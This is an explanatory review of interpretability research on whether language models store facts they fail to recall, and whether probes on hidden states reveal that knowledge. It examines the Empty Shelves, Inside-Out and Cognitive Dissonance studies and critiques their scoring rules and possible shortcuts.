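*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* used only models' outputs to distinguish whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can retrieve it, using a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the storage tests, a model saw the original text up to the missing name or date, then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either test were right.

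The fact counted as known only if the model met the same standard on all four questions asked without that text. Two questions asked for the missing item, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other two asked the reverse, such as which band played its first gig there.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third. By reasoning before answering, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

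The scoring rule exaggerates the difference between storage and retrieval, because passing one of two tests is much easier than passing all four. Suppose that a model passes any test about a popular fact with a probability of 0.96 and any test about a rare one with a probability of 0.89. If the results are independent, the rates are:

| Facts | Passes at least one of two | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|
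| Popular | 99.8% | 85% |
| Rare | 98.8% | 63% |

In this example, the gap between popular and rare facts is 1 point for storage and 22 for recall, even though retrieval is no harder than storage. Gemini 3 Pro's gaps were 5 and 21 points. Real results are not independent, which would weaken the effect, but the scoring rule could still account for much of the difference.

Comparing the two directions gives better evidence, because both used the same number of questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in the reverse. When models chose from several answers, reversed questions were no harder. A model can therefore recognize an answer it fails to produce. The study used no probes, so it does not show whether a probe for such knowledge would transfer.

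### Finding the right answer inside the model

The table shows how often Ruscio and Thompson could read the first token of the right answer from a model's hidden states when the model was about to start its answer with a different token. The ranges cover their eight models.

| Method | Failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own conversion of hidden states into token scores | 23% to 42% |
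| The same conversion, with a fitted correction for each layer | 33% to 43% |
| A trained probe | 27% to 31% |
| A control probe trained with random answers marked as right | 10% to 15% |
| All three real methods agree | 10% to 16% |

The trained probe beat its control in every model, so the training procedure and the choice of candidate answers do not fully explain its result. But the methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable answer as a belief.

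They also found that each model answered 18 to 45 questions correctly with one prompt layout but not with another. Copying the last token's hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%. The models had evidently stored these answers, but the prompt layout affected whether they retrieved them. All the questions came from PopQA, so the experiments do not test whether the trained probe would work on another dataset.

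### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers. For one question, the measure is:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K is like an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

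They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. A linear probe then scored every answer. The table shows Gemma's scores when asked which company produced the Volvo B58 bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

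| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

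Gekhman and colleagues call a K of 1 "perfect knowledge", but with a cut-off of 0.5, this probe would reject both right answers. A probe can rank the answers to one question well and still not be a useful detector across questions.

On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the right answer was always among the choices.

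K compares answers to the same question, so the topic and the subject's popularity can't affect it. Many of the wrong answers, such as BMW, are also plausible to the model, which makes this a harder test than comparing the right answer with answers to other questions.

However, the training data may have introduced a different shortcut. Its right answers were all the model's top answers and matched the reference exactly, while its wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more likely. The probe could have learned to prefer standard names, which the reference answers added to the test would also have. Training a classifier on only the text of the answers could test this.

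The probe's training and test questions were different but covered the same four relations. The results therefore show that its ranking generalizes to new people, products and books, but they don't show whether it generalizes to other relations or datasets.

### When a probe and the model's output disagree

When a probe is more accurate than a model's outputs, it does not always mean that the model knows something it fails to express. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues compared linear probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). The table gives accuracies.

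| Dataset | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

They then examined how confident the probe and the output were when the two disagreed. If the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, the model appears to encode the right answer but output a different one. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

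A weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities, with weights chosen on separate examples, improved on the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. For GPT-J on SciQ, it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. The output must therefore contain useful information that the probe misses.

The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models had received no training on these tasks. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but was 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. The hidden-knowledge experiment also compared a trained probe with output scores from a model without such training. A fairer comparison would also train the model to express its judgement in its output.

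Each probe in *Cognitive Dissonance* was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these results do not show whether the advantage would transfer.

### What each kind of result supports

If a probe beats suitable baselines on new items from its training dataset, it is a useful detector for that setting. The probes in *Inside-Out* and *Cognitive Dissonance* support this kind of claim. Such a probe may be enough for a developer who wants to flag errors on one type of question, even if it relies partly on the topic or on how well the model recalls the subject.

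When a probe succeeds on datasets that differ from its training data, the result supports the stronger claim that the model has a signal shared across the tested domains. Marks and Tegmark, for example, found that probes trained on statements about numbers also worked on statements about translations. Such results don't show whether the signal exists in untested domains. To show that the signal tracks truth, researchers also need to test cases where truth conflicts with association, common belief or the model's own judgement.

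To show that a model has a general representation of truth and uses it, researchers need a probe that transfers broadly and succeeds on conflict cases, as well as interventions that change the model's answers in the expected way. These results must all concern the same representation, because the direction that best predicts truth across domains may not be one the model relies on, as Ying and colleagues' steering experiments suggest.
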